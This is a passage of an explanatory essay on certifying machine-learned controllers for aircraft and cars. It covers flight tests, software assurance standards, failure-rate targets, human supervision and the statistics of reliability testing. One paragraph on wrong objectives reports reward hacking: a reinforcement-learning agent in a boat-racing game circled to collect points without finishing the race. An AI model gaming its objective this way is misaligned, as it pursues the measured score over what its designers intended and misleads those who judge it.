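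In one set of flights, the engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one stuck, a pitch command produced only half the expected effect and also made the aircraft roll. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that the network generally improved the pitch response. But the aircraft also tended toward *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

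Another test made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings near the nose, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the network improved the stability margins in this test. These were only two simulated failures, but they show why a measured improvement on one axis isn't enough, since the pilot is also part of the control loop and reacts to changes in how the aircraft behaves.

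### What software assurance loses

Engineers also check how a controller's software was developed. The usual aviation standards depend on engineers writing down what the software must do, linking each piece of code to a written requirement, and testing until all the code has been run. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain how machine learning undermines all three practices.

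The first difficulty is that engineers can't write exact requirements for some tasks given to learned controllers. They can specify that a system shall sound a warning below 500 feet if the landing gear is up, but they can't specify exactly which patterns of pixels are a runway. Thousands of labelled images therefore serve as part of the requirement. If none of the images shows a wet runway at dusk, the requirement doesn't cover that case, and a reviewer won't discover the gap by reading the written requirements.

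Engineers normally link each requirement to the code that implements it, a practice known as *traceability*, which helps them find missing functions and code that nobody asked for. In a neural network, one weight may contribute to thousands of different outputs, and no particular requirement explains why it is 0.013 and not 0.014. Engineers can record which data and training run produced each version of the network, which helps them investigate a failure but doesn't explain what an individual weight is for.

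*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. If a hand-written program has a special branch for a failed sensor and no test makes the sensor fail, the coverage report shows an unused branch, so the testers know they have missed something. A typical network has no such branches. It performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test can exercise every neuron and achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A test of one approach in clear weather would therefore get the same score as tests of a million varied approaches.

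They also warn that moving a network from the powerful computers used in training to the small ones on board can subtly change its output. But they reject the idea that networks are unpredictable. A trained network responds consistently to similar inputs, and its outputs reflect statistical patterns in its data.

Without traceability and coverage, engineers lose evidence they are used to having, but this loss doesn't make a controller more likely to fail. That evidence was already limited, because full coverage shows that the tests ran all the code but can't show that the requirements were right.

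### Wrong objectives, unfamiliar conditions and retraining

A learning algorithm optimizes the score its designers give it, even when that score doesn't reflect what they want. In a well-known 2016 case, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as the reward. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It scored higher than human players typically did, even though it didn't finish the race. That error was easy to see, but if a driving controller's objective slightly undervalued braking distance, engineers might not notice until the car was on a wet road.

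Distribution shift is another reason for caution. *Science of Safe AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists unknown events outside the training data as a central difficulty for learned controllers. It also notes that robustness tests in computer vision often use small artificial changes to an image, while the changes that matter in practice come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

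A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how a whole system can fail in an unexpected situation. An Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the class changed, so it couldn't predict her path properly. It also wasn't designed to allow for pedestrians outside crossings. The person supervising the car wasn't watching the road. Some of these failures came from engineers' design choices, so more training data alone might not have prevented the crash.

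Retraining a controller on examples of a failure can change its behaviour in other cases. Suppose engineers fit a one-parameter policy, u = θx, to two examples, a command of 1 at x = 1 and a command of 2 at x = 2. Setting θ = 1 fits both exactly. They then find that the machine needs a command of 6 at x = 3, add that example and refit by least squares. This raises θ to 23/14, or about 1.64, so the command at x = 1 rises by 64% although it was already right. With a lookup table, they could have changed one entry and left the rest alone. A large network has enough parameters to fit all three examples, but ordinary training does not confine changes to the cases that need them.

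An update may also reach every machine in a fleet on the same day, so a new flaw could affect all of them at once. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of the same flaw.

### What practising engineers report

Most of these reasons come from researchers and technical specialists, and there is less direct evidence of what ordinary product engineers think. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn et al., 2023) reports open-ended interviews with ten people who develop machine learning for critical applications in automotive and telecommunications. The study identified 17 underlying challenges in specifying training data and the runtime monitors that check a system while it operates.

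The engineers said that they had difficulty explaining a model's decisions and that monitors take up processing time and memory that small on-board computers may not have. They also found it hard to specify what a monitor should do, because they lacked suitable metrics and guidance from safety standards. In other interviews, engineers complained of unclear requirements, poor communication, a vaguely defined operational design domain, and a lack of guidelines for choosing data.

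These are mostly complaints about not knowing what to specify. Stability margins and structural coverage aren't prominent in them, though this may be because of the questions asked. Heyn and colleagues started from the view that major uncertainty about how to specify data and monitors made the system's final function uncertain too. The interviews support the claim about specifying data and monitors, but the effect on the system's final function is the researchers' own interpretation.

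Ten interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Everyone interviewed was already building such systems, so the sample leaves out anyone who considered machine learning and decided against it. The interviews also can't show which of the 17 challenges, if any, has kept a product off the market.

Researchers' claims about industry need similar care. *Science of Safe AI* suggests that safety is a lower priority for the AI industry because it is hard to make money from, and is therefore a good subject for publicly funded academic research. The participants were overwhelmingly university researchers, who would benefit from that funding. They may be right, but their report includes no survey of companies to support the claim.

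### The 737 MAX and the cost of refusing

Hand-written control software can also kill people. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It measured that angle with one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

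MCAS involved no machine learning, and its code did what its requirements specified. The requirements were wrong, as was Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly. Traceability and structural coverage couldn't have revealed either mistake, because they only check code against requirements. Every aircraft of the type had the same faulty design, so fleet-wide flaws aren't unique to learned controllers.

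The case does show one advantage of hand-written software. Engineers could find the faulty logic and change it. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and can't command more than the pilot can counteract with the control column. Reviewers could examine each change separately. If a neural network had made the same mistake, engineers could have put similar limits around it, but correcting the network itself would have meant retraining it and checking all its other behaviour again.

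Relying on human operators is also risky. Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96, and ground control kept telling him that he was in good shape. People do nearly all the driving on US roads, where crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year. If a learned controller would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay in adopting it everywhere would result in about 4,000 preventable deaths. Widespread adoption also carries a risk of similar size, since a controller that raised deaths by a tenth would add about 4,000 a year if it were used everywhere.

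Engineers who hesitate therefore need to show that waiting is likely to do less harm than going ahead, and listing the ways learned controllers differ from ordinary software isn't enough to show this. Their best argument for waiting is that releasing a bad controller is harder to correct than delaying a good one. A company that delays a good controller can start with a few vehicles and release it widely a year later, once it has better evidence. If a company puts a bad controller in every vehicle at once, people may die before anyone has enough crash data to notice the problem. This argument supports introducing a promising controller gradually but gives little reason to refuse it altogether.

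## How reliable must a controller be, and how does its authority change that?

The acceptable failure rate for a controller depends on the consequences of a failure and on whether someone could intervene. Regulators and standards committees have set figures for aircraft, cars and machinery. Engineers devised these figures mainly for parts that break or wear out, which makes the figures hard to apply to a neural network that can misread an image even when it runs exactly as built.

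### Targets for aircraft, cars and machines

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aircraft, sets a maximum probability for failures in each severity class. A minor failure condition slightly increases the crew's workload. A major one cuts safety margins significantly and may injure people. A hazardous one may kill a few people, or overload the crew so badly that they can't be relied on to fly accurately. A catastrophic one kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 at each step, from about 10⁻³ per flight hour for minor conditions to about 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

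The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It adds that the values aren't accident-rate goals and that meeting them isn't enough alone. For example, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, even if its calculated probability is below 10⁻⁹.

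The main standard for cars is ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, based on how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. They also set a *safety goal* for each hazard, such as never braking hard without cause at motorway speed. At ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate the goal less than once in 100 million hours.

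ISO 13849 covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people, such as an interlock that stops a robot when someone opens the gate. Its performance levels run from a to e, and each corresponds to a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour.

Driving as a whole has no such official target, and people usually compare automated cars with the current death rate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives a lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. But the full-year 2025 figure is the fairer one to use, because the rate tends to be higher in the second half of the year. NHTSA's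 *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* shows the quarterly rate rising from 0.99 to 1.17 during 2014, for instance.

The table gives every rate in failures or deaths per hour. The road figure assumes an average speed of 30 miles per hour; at 40, it would be a third higher.

| Field | Grade | Upper limit per hour | About one in | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
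| Large aircraft | Minor | 10⁻³ | 1,000 hours | One failure condition, averaged over flights |
| | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | |
| | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours | |
| | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours | |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | ASIL A | none | | Random hardware failures that violate one safety goal |
| | ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours | |
| | ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours | |
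| Machinery (ISO 13849) | Level a | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours | Dangerous failures of one safety function |
| | Level b | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | |
| | Level c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours | |
| | Level d | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours | |
| | Level e | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours | |
| US driving, 2025 | (observed, not a limit) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 million hours | All road deaths, whatever the cause |

The figures in the third column measure different things, so the 330-fold gap between aviation and the road does not mean that aviation is 330 times as strict. The aviation limit applies to a single failure condition, of which an aircraft may have dozens, while the road death rate includes deaths caused by drunk drivers, ice and people who step out without looking. The ASIL D limit is about 33 times lower than the road death rate, but it covers only hardware failures, so a car could meet it comfortably and still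 drive badly.

### Why software has no failure rate

A manufacturer can estimate how often a type of chip fails by running thousands of them. Software doesn't wear out. Any mistake in it is in every copy from the start and causes trouble whenever certain inputs occur. EASA explains that safety assessments of conventional aviation systems treat only hardware as failing at random and don't quantify the reliability of the software itself. Analysts include the chance that a sensor supplies bad data or that the computer breaks.

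Developers must work to an *assurance level* instead. In aviation, the levels run from A, for software that could cause a catastrophe, to E, for software that can't affect safety. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. ISO 26262 also recommends stricter software methods as the ASIL rises.

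Nobody has measured whether Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The FAA reasons that engineers can't test every state of a complex system, so they should look for mistakes in its requirements, design and code with effort that matches the harm a mistake could do.

ISO 26262 also doesn't fully cover learned controllers. It addresses malfunctions, but a network that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky hasn't malfunctioned in that sense, because every part of it is working. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by the limits of a function that works as designed. It leaves developers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria, and it has no table equivalent to ISO 26262's hardware targets.

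### What follows for a component with a measurable error rate

A neural network doesn't fit this division between hardware and software. It runs as software, but developers can count its mistakes on test data, and some will usually remain however carefully they work. EASA therefore wants developers both to follow a rigorous process and, where the safety assessment needs numbers, to derive a cautious probability for each way the network can fail. That estimate has to include a margin for the drop in performance on new data. The agency acknowledges that linking machine-learning error rates to safety analysis is still difficult.

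Two equally accurate networks can have very different rates of dangerous failure, depending on whether their errors cluster. Suppose a camera-based landing aid processes ten images a second and misplaces the runway in one image out of 10,000. It will get 3.6 images wrong per hour, while the target for a hazardous failure is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Most of those errors do no harm if other software smooths the results and is misled only by five wrong images in a row. If the errors are independent, that happens about 36,000 × (10⁻⁴)⁵ = 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ times per hour, far below the target. If they come in bursts of ten, because glare lasts about a second, it happens 0.36 times per hour, which is 10¹⁵ times as often.

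The error rate per image is almost useless for this purpose unless engineers also know how the errors cluster, including by weather. If the one error in 10,000 images occurs only in low sun, and low sun affects one approach in a hundred, the error rate on those approaches is one in a hundred images. The FAA doesn't let manufacturers average such a risk over all flights. If a failure arises only in certain operations, its probability has to meet the target in those operations. When the aircraft is designed to handle a condition, such as landing in cloud, analysts normally assign that condition a probability of 1.

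Installing a second copy of the network wouldn't help much either. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and two identical networks that receive the same image with glare in it will make the same mistake. A different kind of sensor, or a backup that works on other principles, is more likely to qualify as independent.

The calculation is somewhat unfair to networks, because it treats a hand-written program with an undiscovered mistake, such as MCAS, as perfect but counts a network's known error rate. But the rigour that justifies leaving software out of the calculation depends on written requirements and traceable code, which a network largely lacks. For now, EASA doesn't accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels. Whether testing could demonstrate the required rates is a separate and difficult question.

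### From advising to acting alone

The same network can face very different demands depending on what it is allowed to do. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5, and EASA sorts aviation systems by how much authority the human user keeps. The same level number means different things on the two scales, so "Level 2" systems in a car and a cockpit aren't necessarily alike. The scales correspond roughly as follows.

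| What the system does | SAE level | EASA level | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs, warns or recommends | 0 | 1A (information), 1B (decisions) | Decides and acts |
| Acts under constant supervision | 1 (steering or speed), 2 (both) | 2A, 2B | Watches and can step in at any time |
| Acts, and calls for a person when necessary | 3 | 3A | Steps in when alerted |
| Acts without needing a person | 4 (within set conditions), 5 (everywhere) | 3B | Nothing |

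The SAE and EASA levels match only loosely in places. SAE Level 0 includes automatic emergency braking, which acts briefly without a person's approval. EASA's example for Level 3A is an operator who oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert, which is quite unlike a driver who has to take back the wheel. EASA's detailed guidance stopped at Level 2 until June 2026, when EASA (2026) published a proposed version that extends it to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning.

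On both scales, the level determines which errors a person has a chance to catch, and so what the developer has to show. It doesn't measure quality, and a Level 4 car can drive worse than a Level 2 car with an attentive person in it. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, says assurance effort should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

A system that only advises is dangerous when it gives bad advice and someone follows it. If a landing aid goes blank, the pilot looks out of the window, but if it shows the runway 50 metres to the left of its true position, the pilot may believe it. Developers need evidence of how often the advice is wrong and how often users notice. For a supervised system, they also need to show that a person can notice errors in time, while the system is already acting. When a system acts alone, no one is there to catch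 its errors, so its own failure rate has to meet the whole safety target. It also has to detect when conditions have gone beyond its design and stop safely.

SAE Level 3 is harder to provide evidence for than its position in the middle of the automation scale suggests. The driver may look away until the car requests help, so the car has to detect that it needs help seconds in advance. If it fails to detect an error, there is effectively no human backup for that error.

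The ASIL grades are less strict when a human supervisor is more likely to prevent the harm. For a steering fault that could kill, in a situation that comes up on most journeys, the grade is B if at least 99% of drivers could easily avoid the harm, C if at least 90% could, and D if fewer could. If the driver is removed, the same fault is graded D.

### How well people supervise

There is good reason to doubt that a supervisor of a nearly perfect system reaches 90%. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people drive on a test track in cars with highly reliable assistance. The researchers told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. After about half an hour, the car failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Reminders to pay attention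 had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but they apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

The study used one kind of surprise on a test track, so the 28% shouldn't be applied to motorways. If supervisors caught 72% of dangerous errors, the combined system would be 3.6 times safer than the machine alone, but moving up one severity class in aviation requires a 100-fold improvement. The result also casts doubt on cameras that check where the driver is looking, since those drivers would have passed.

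Handing control back to a person can also be slow. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency and no deadline. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over.

Aviation treats pilot reliability only roughly, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. Instead, specialists check, with tests where necessary, that pilots will recognise the warning and that the response doesn't overload them. If so, the safety analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Boeing made this kind of assumption about MCAS. The assumption works best for failures that are obvious, such as an engine fire, but a learned controller can be wrong without setting off any alarm.

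EASA now warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The FIA, the federation of motoring clubs, made a similar point about cars in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, and added that people can mistake advanced hands-free assistance for a car that drives itself. Before counting human supervision toward a system's safety, a developer should have to test ordinary users on rare failures that give no warning and measure how many they catch.

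### How safe is safe enough?

None of the hardware targets settles how well a driverless car should drive. Four standards compete for that job.

One standard is to be *safer than the average driver*. It is easy to understand, and regulators can check it against crash statistics once enough cars are on the road. A car that meets it should also prevent deaths straight away, which is a reason not to wait for something better. But impaired drivers raise the average crash rate. Suppose 5% of miles are driven by people so impaired that they crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times that of an unimpaired driver, and a car that beats the average by 10% is still about 30% worse than an unimpaired driver. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, has warned the government that aggregate comparisons can hide differences in experience, impairment and conditions.

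British law uses the *careful and competent driver* instead. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for at least that level. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport proposes to set the standard at exactly that level. It argues that this level is already above that of the average driver, who may be skilled but isn't always careful, and that a stricter standard would delay the benefits and depart from international rules. Critics call the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired. When an earlier government consulted on the idea, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

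The department decided against attaching a numerical target to the phrase because early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, and because crash counts arrive only after a car has been authorised. It would instead assess behaviour that examiners can test beforehand, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department also believes that cars which behave this way will improve road safety overall, but that is harder to accept for a learned controller. A driving examiner can infer a lot from a short test because people who handle a roundabout well can generally also recognise a cyclist lying in the road, and nobody can assume that of a network. The definition is also flexible. A proposal in the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, whether with a model of a reference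 driver or with a list of behaviours, so two companies could meet the same standard by different tests.

A *positive balance of risk* means less harm overall with the technology than without it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing in 2017, and the British Act has a similar second aim, that road safety should be better than it would otherwise have been. This standard includes effects that a comparison of drivers leaves out. If very cautious robot cars provoked other motorists into reckless overtaking, as one respondent to the British government feared, the resulting crashes would count. However, total harm can fall while the risk to one group rises. If deaths fell from 80 to 40 among people in cars and rose from 20 to 40 among pedestrians, the balance would be positive, but pedestrians would have good reason to object. The *Automated vehicles*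 consultation addresses this with a principle against any disproportionate increase in risk to one group.

The last candidate is *absence of unreasonable risk*, ISO 26262's definition of safety. It focuses on particular hazards, so a car with an excellent overall record would still fail if it regularly overlooked people in wheelchairs and its maker could have fixed that. Engineers can also apply it before there are any crash statistics. But somebody has to decide what is unreasonable. The standard refers to society's moral concepts, which give an engineer very little to calculate with, and a company may judge its own risks leniently.

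International regulators have combined two of these. The draft that a UN working party adopted in January 2026 requires automated driving systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk and at least as good as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The UN forum adopted the rules in June with support from major car markets, including China, the European Union and the United States (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers have to support their claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, says they also can't rely on systems that modify themselves as they drive.

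It makes sense to combine a comparison with a good driver and a search for unreasonable risks, because each can miss problems the other would catch. A car with a bizarre flaw can still compare well with a good driver if it is excellent otherwise, while a search for unreasonable risks can miss a car that is slightly worse than people at everything. Neither sets an acceptable number of deaths per mile, so manufacturers and regulators still have to agree on one before anyone can work out how many miles of testing would be enough.

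## How much testing would show that reliability, and can simulation shorten it?

Once regulators have chosen an acceptable failure rate, engineers can calculate how long they must test a controller to show that it meets that rate. The test would take a few months for some industrial machines, more than a decade for a small fleet of cars, and hundreds of thousands of years for the worst failures in aviation. Engineers can shorten it by using what they already knew about the controller, or by simulating the dangerous situations. Both approaches replace test time with assumptions, which also need evidence.

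### A test without failures

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of r per mile, and a failure in one mile doesn't affect the chance of a failure in the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A bad controller can get through a short test by luck. To keep the chance of this at 5% or less for every controller with a rate of r or worse, testers have to make n large enough for e^(−rn) to fall to 0.05. If C is the confidence level, here 95%, the number of failure-free miles is

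n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, a test at 95% confidence must cover three times the average distance between failures at the highest acceptable rate. The same formula works for hours or flights.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, applied this formula to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, very close to the 2025 rate. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ means driving about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

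For aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, n is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 342 years. The lowest performance level for machinery allows up to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, so ten copies of a machine running continuously could complete the required 30,000 hours in about four months.

The 95% means that a controller whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20, not that a controller which passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. Good controllers often fail the same test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of their rate has a 74% chance.

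### Tests with failures, and comparisons with human drivers

If testers want to allow for some failures, they need a longer test. The chance of seeing k failures or fewer at the limiting rate must now equal 1 − C:

e^(−rn) × [1 + rn + (rn)²/2! + … + (rn)ᵏ/k!] = 1 − C

The table gives the solutions for a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed (millions) | Deaths per 100 million miles in the test |
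|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | 0 |
| 1 | 435 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 578 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 711 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1,556 | 0.64 |

The first death adds 160 million miles to the required test distance. Testers also have to decide in advance how many deaths the test will allow. If they plan for none but extend the test to 435 million miles when one occurs, a car whose true death rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

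Showing that self-driving cars are somewhat safer than human drivers requires a different calculation, because cars only 20% safer will have dozens of deaths in any test long enough to show the difference. Over 5 billion miles, the human rate would lead to about 54 deaths and the safer cars' rate to about 43. The cars' count typically varies by six or seven either way through chance, so a gap of 11 is just enough for 95% confidence.

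Even then, the test would detect the improvement only half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that detecting it with 80% probability would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for their 100 cars. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles. The required distance is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between the cars' death rate and the human one. These figures also assume that the human death rate is known exactly, and any uncertainty about it makes the test longer.

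Counting less severe events gives answers much sooner. With 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles as the benchmark, a failure-free test takes only 1.6 million miles, and detecting a 20% improvement takes 65 million. Crash counts can therefore be informative years before death counts. But they are evidence about deaths only if the new cars' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers' crashes. That may not hold, because a learned controller could avoid most car-park scrapes and still make a rare mistake at motorway speed.

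Critics have attacked the assumption of 100 cars in Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation. Such a fleet would take 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles they calculate are needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. On a mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, called the assumption silly and pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND calculation is about whether to allow mass use in the first place, not whether a large fleet has proved safe in service. Jones's arithmetic is right, but somebody has to approve the 100,000 cars before they can produce the evidence. A company can avoid this problem by expanding gradually, as Waymo has done with its driverless mileage.

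### Why testing alone can't show ultra-high reliability

Two papers published in 1993 set out the general problem for safety-critical software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

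Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined several ways around this. One was to extrapolate from the improvement seen as engineers fix faults, but finding enough faults would take too long. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

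Testing faster than real time helps when a system acts rarely. If the system receives one input a day and the tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.3 years. But a flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli expected its software to use most of the available computing power, which would leave little for speeding up the test.

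Another idea is to have three separately written programs vote. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. No feasible test can establish independence at these rates, either. Suppose each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and joint failures occur 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Training on the same data can also make neural networks fail together.

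Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how far a clean test should change someone's mind. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who knows nothing about the system beforehand, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

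t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. The chance of another billion reaches 50% only after a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who claims much higher reliability after a short test must be relying mostly on what they believed before it.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore looked at what could justify a strong initial belief, such as a development method with a good record. Again for someone with no other information, if the method has succeeded in all of n projects, the expected chance that it will succeed in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, leaving an 8% chance that the new system won't meet its target, which is a lot when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

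Both papers argue that a feasible test can't distinguish a system that meets the target from one that misses it by several orders of magnitude. Neither paper shows that such systems are unsafe or concludes that the target is unreasonable. Even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of suffering the failure at some point in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

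In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to being quoted as setting a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Faster computers had also made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt then becomes whether engineers can trust the simulation and the program that judges its results.

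### Counting what engineers knew before the test

A company should have some reason to think a car is safe before putting it on the road. The RAND formula doesn't account for this. Ordinary Bayesian inference does, but it requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and engineers rarely know enough to supply one. If they choose a distribution for convenience, its shape can make the estimate unjustifiably optimistic, and a test with few or no failures won't correct that.

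*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few specific statements. It then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with them. In an example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, engineers have confidence θ, before road testing, that the death rate is no higher than a very low value ε. They want to show that it is below a less demanding limit, p. The worst case puts all their confidence exactly at ε and all their doubt at a rate just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, their confidence is at least

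C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and ε a hundredth of that. If the engineers start out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or about 0.75. They need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as people. If they start out 10% confident, they need 476 million miles. If they start out 50% confident, they need 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure.

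The required mileage also depends heavily on θ. If the engineers start with 95% confidence, they don't need to drive at all. In the 69-million-mile case, the test only reduces their doubt from 10% to 5%, and the rest of their confidence comes from earlier evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety system that works alongside the learned one and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. That is a reasonable source, but 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is still a very strong claim. To justify it, engineers would need to know how often similar claims have turned out to be true. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such data, even on how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

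The advantage also disappears once deaths occur, because it depends on the belief that the car is a hundred times safer than people, and deaths are strong evidence against that belief. In another example, with 43 deaths and a limit 20% below the human rate, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, while a standard Bayesian calculation with a flat initial distribution requires 6.4 billion. Aviation's target also remains impractical to demonstrate with this method. Even with 90% initial confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹ per hour, showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ takes about 755 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years.

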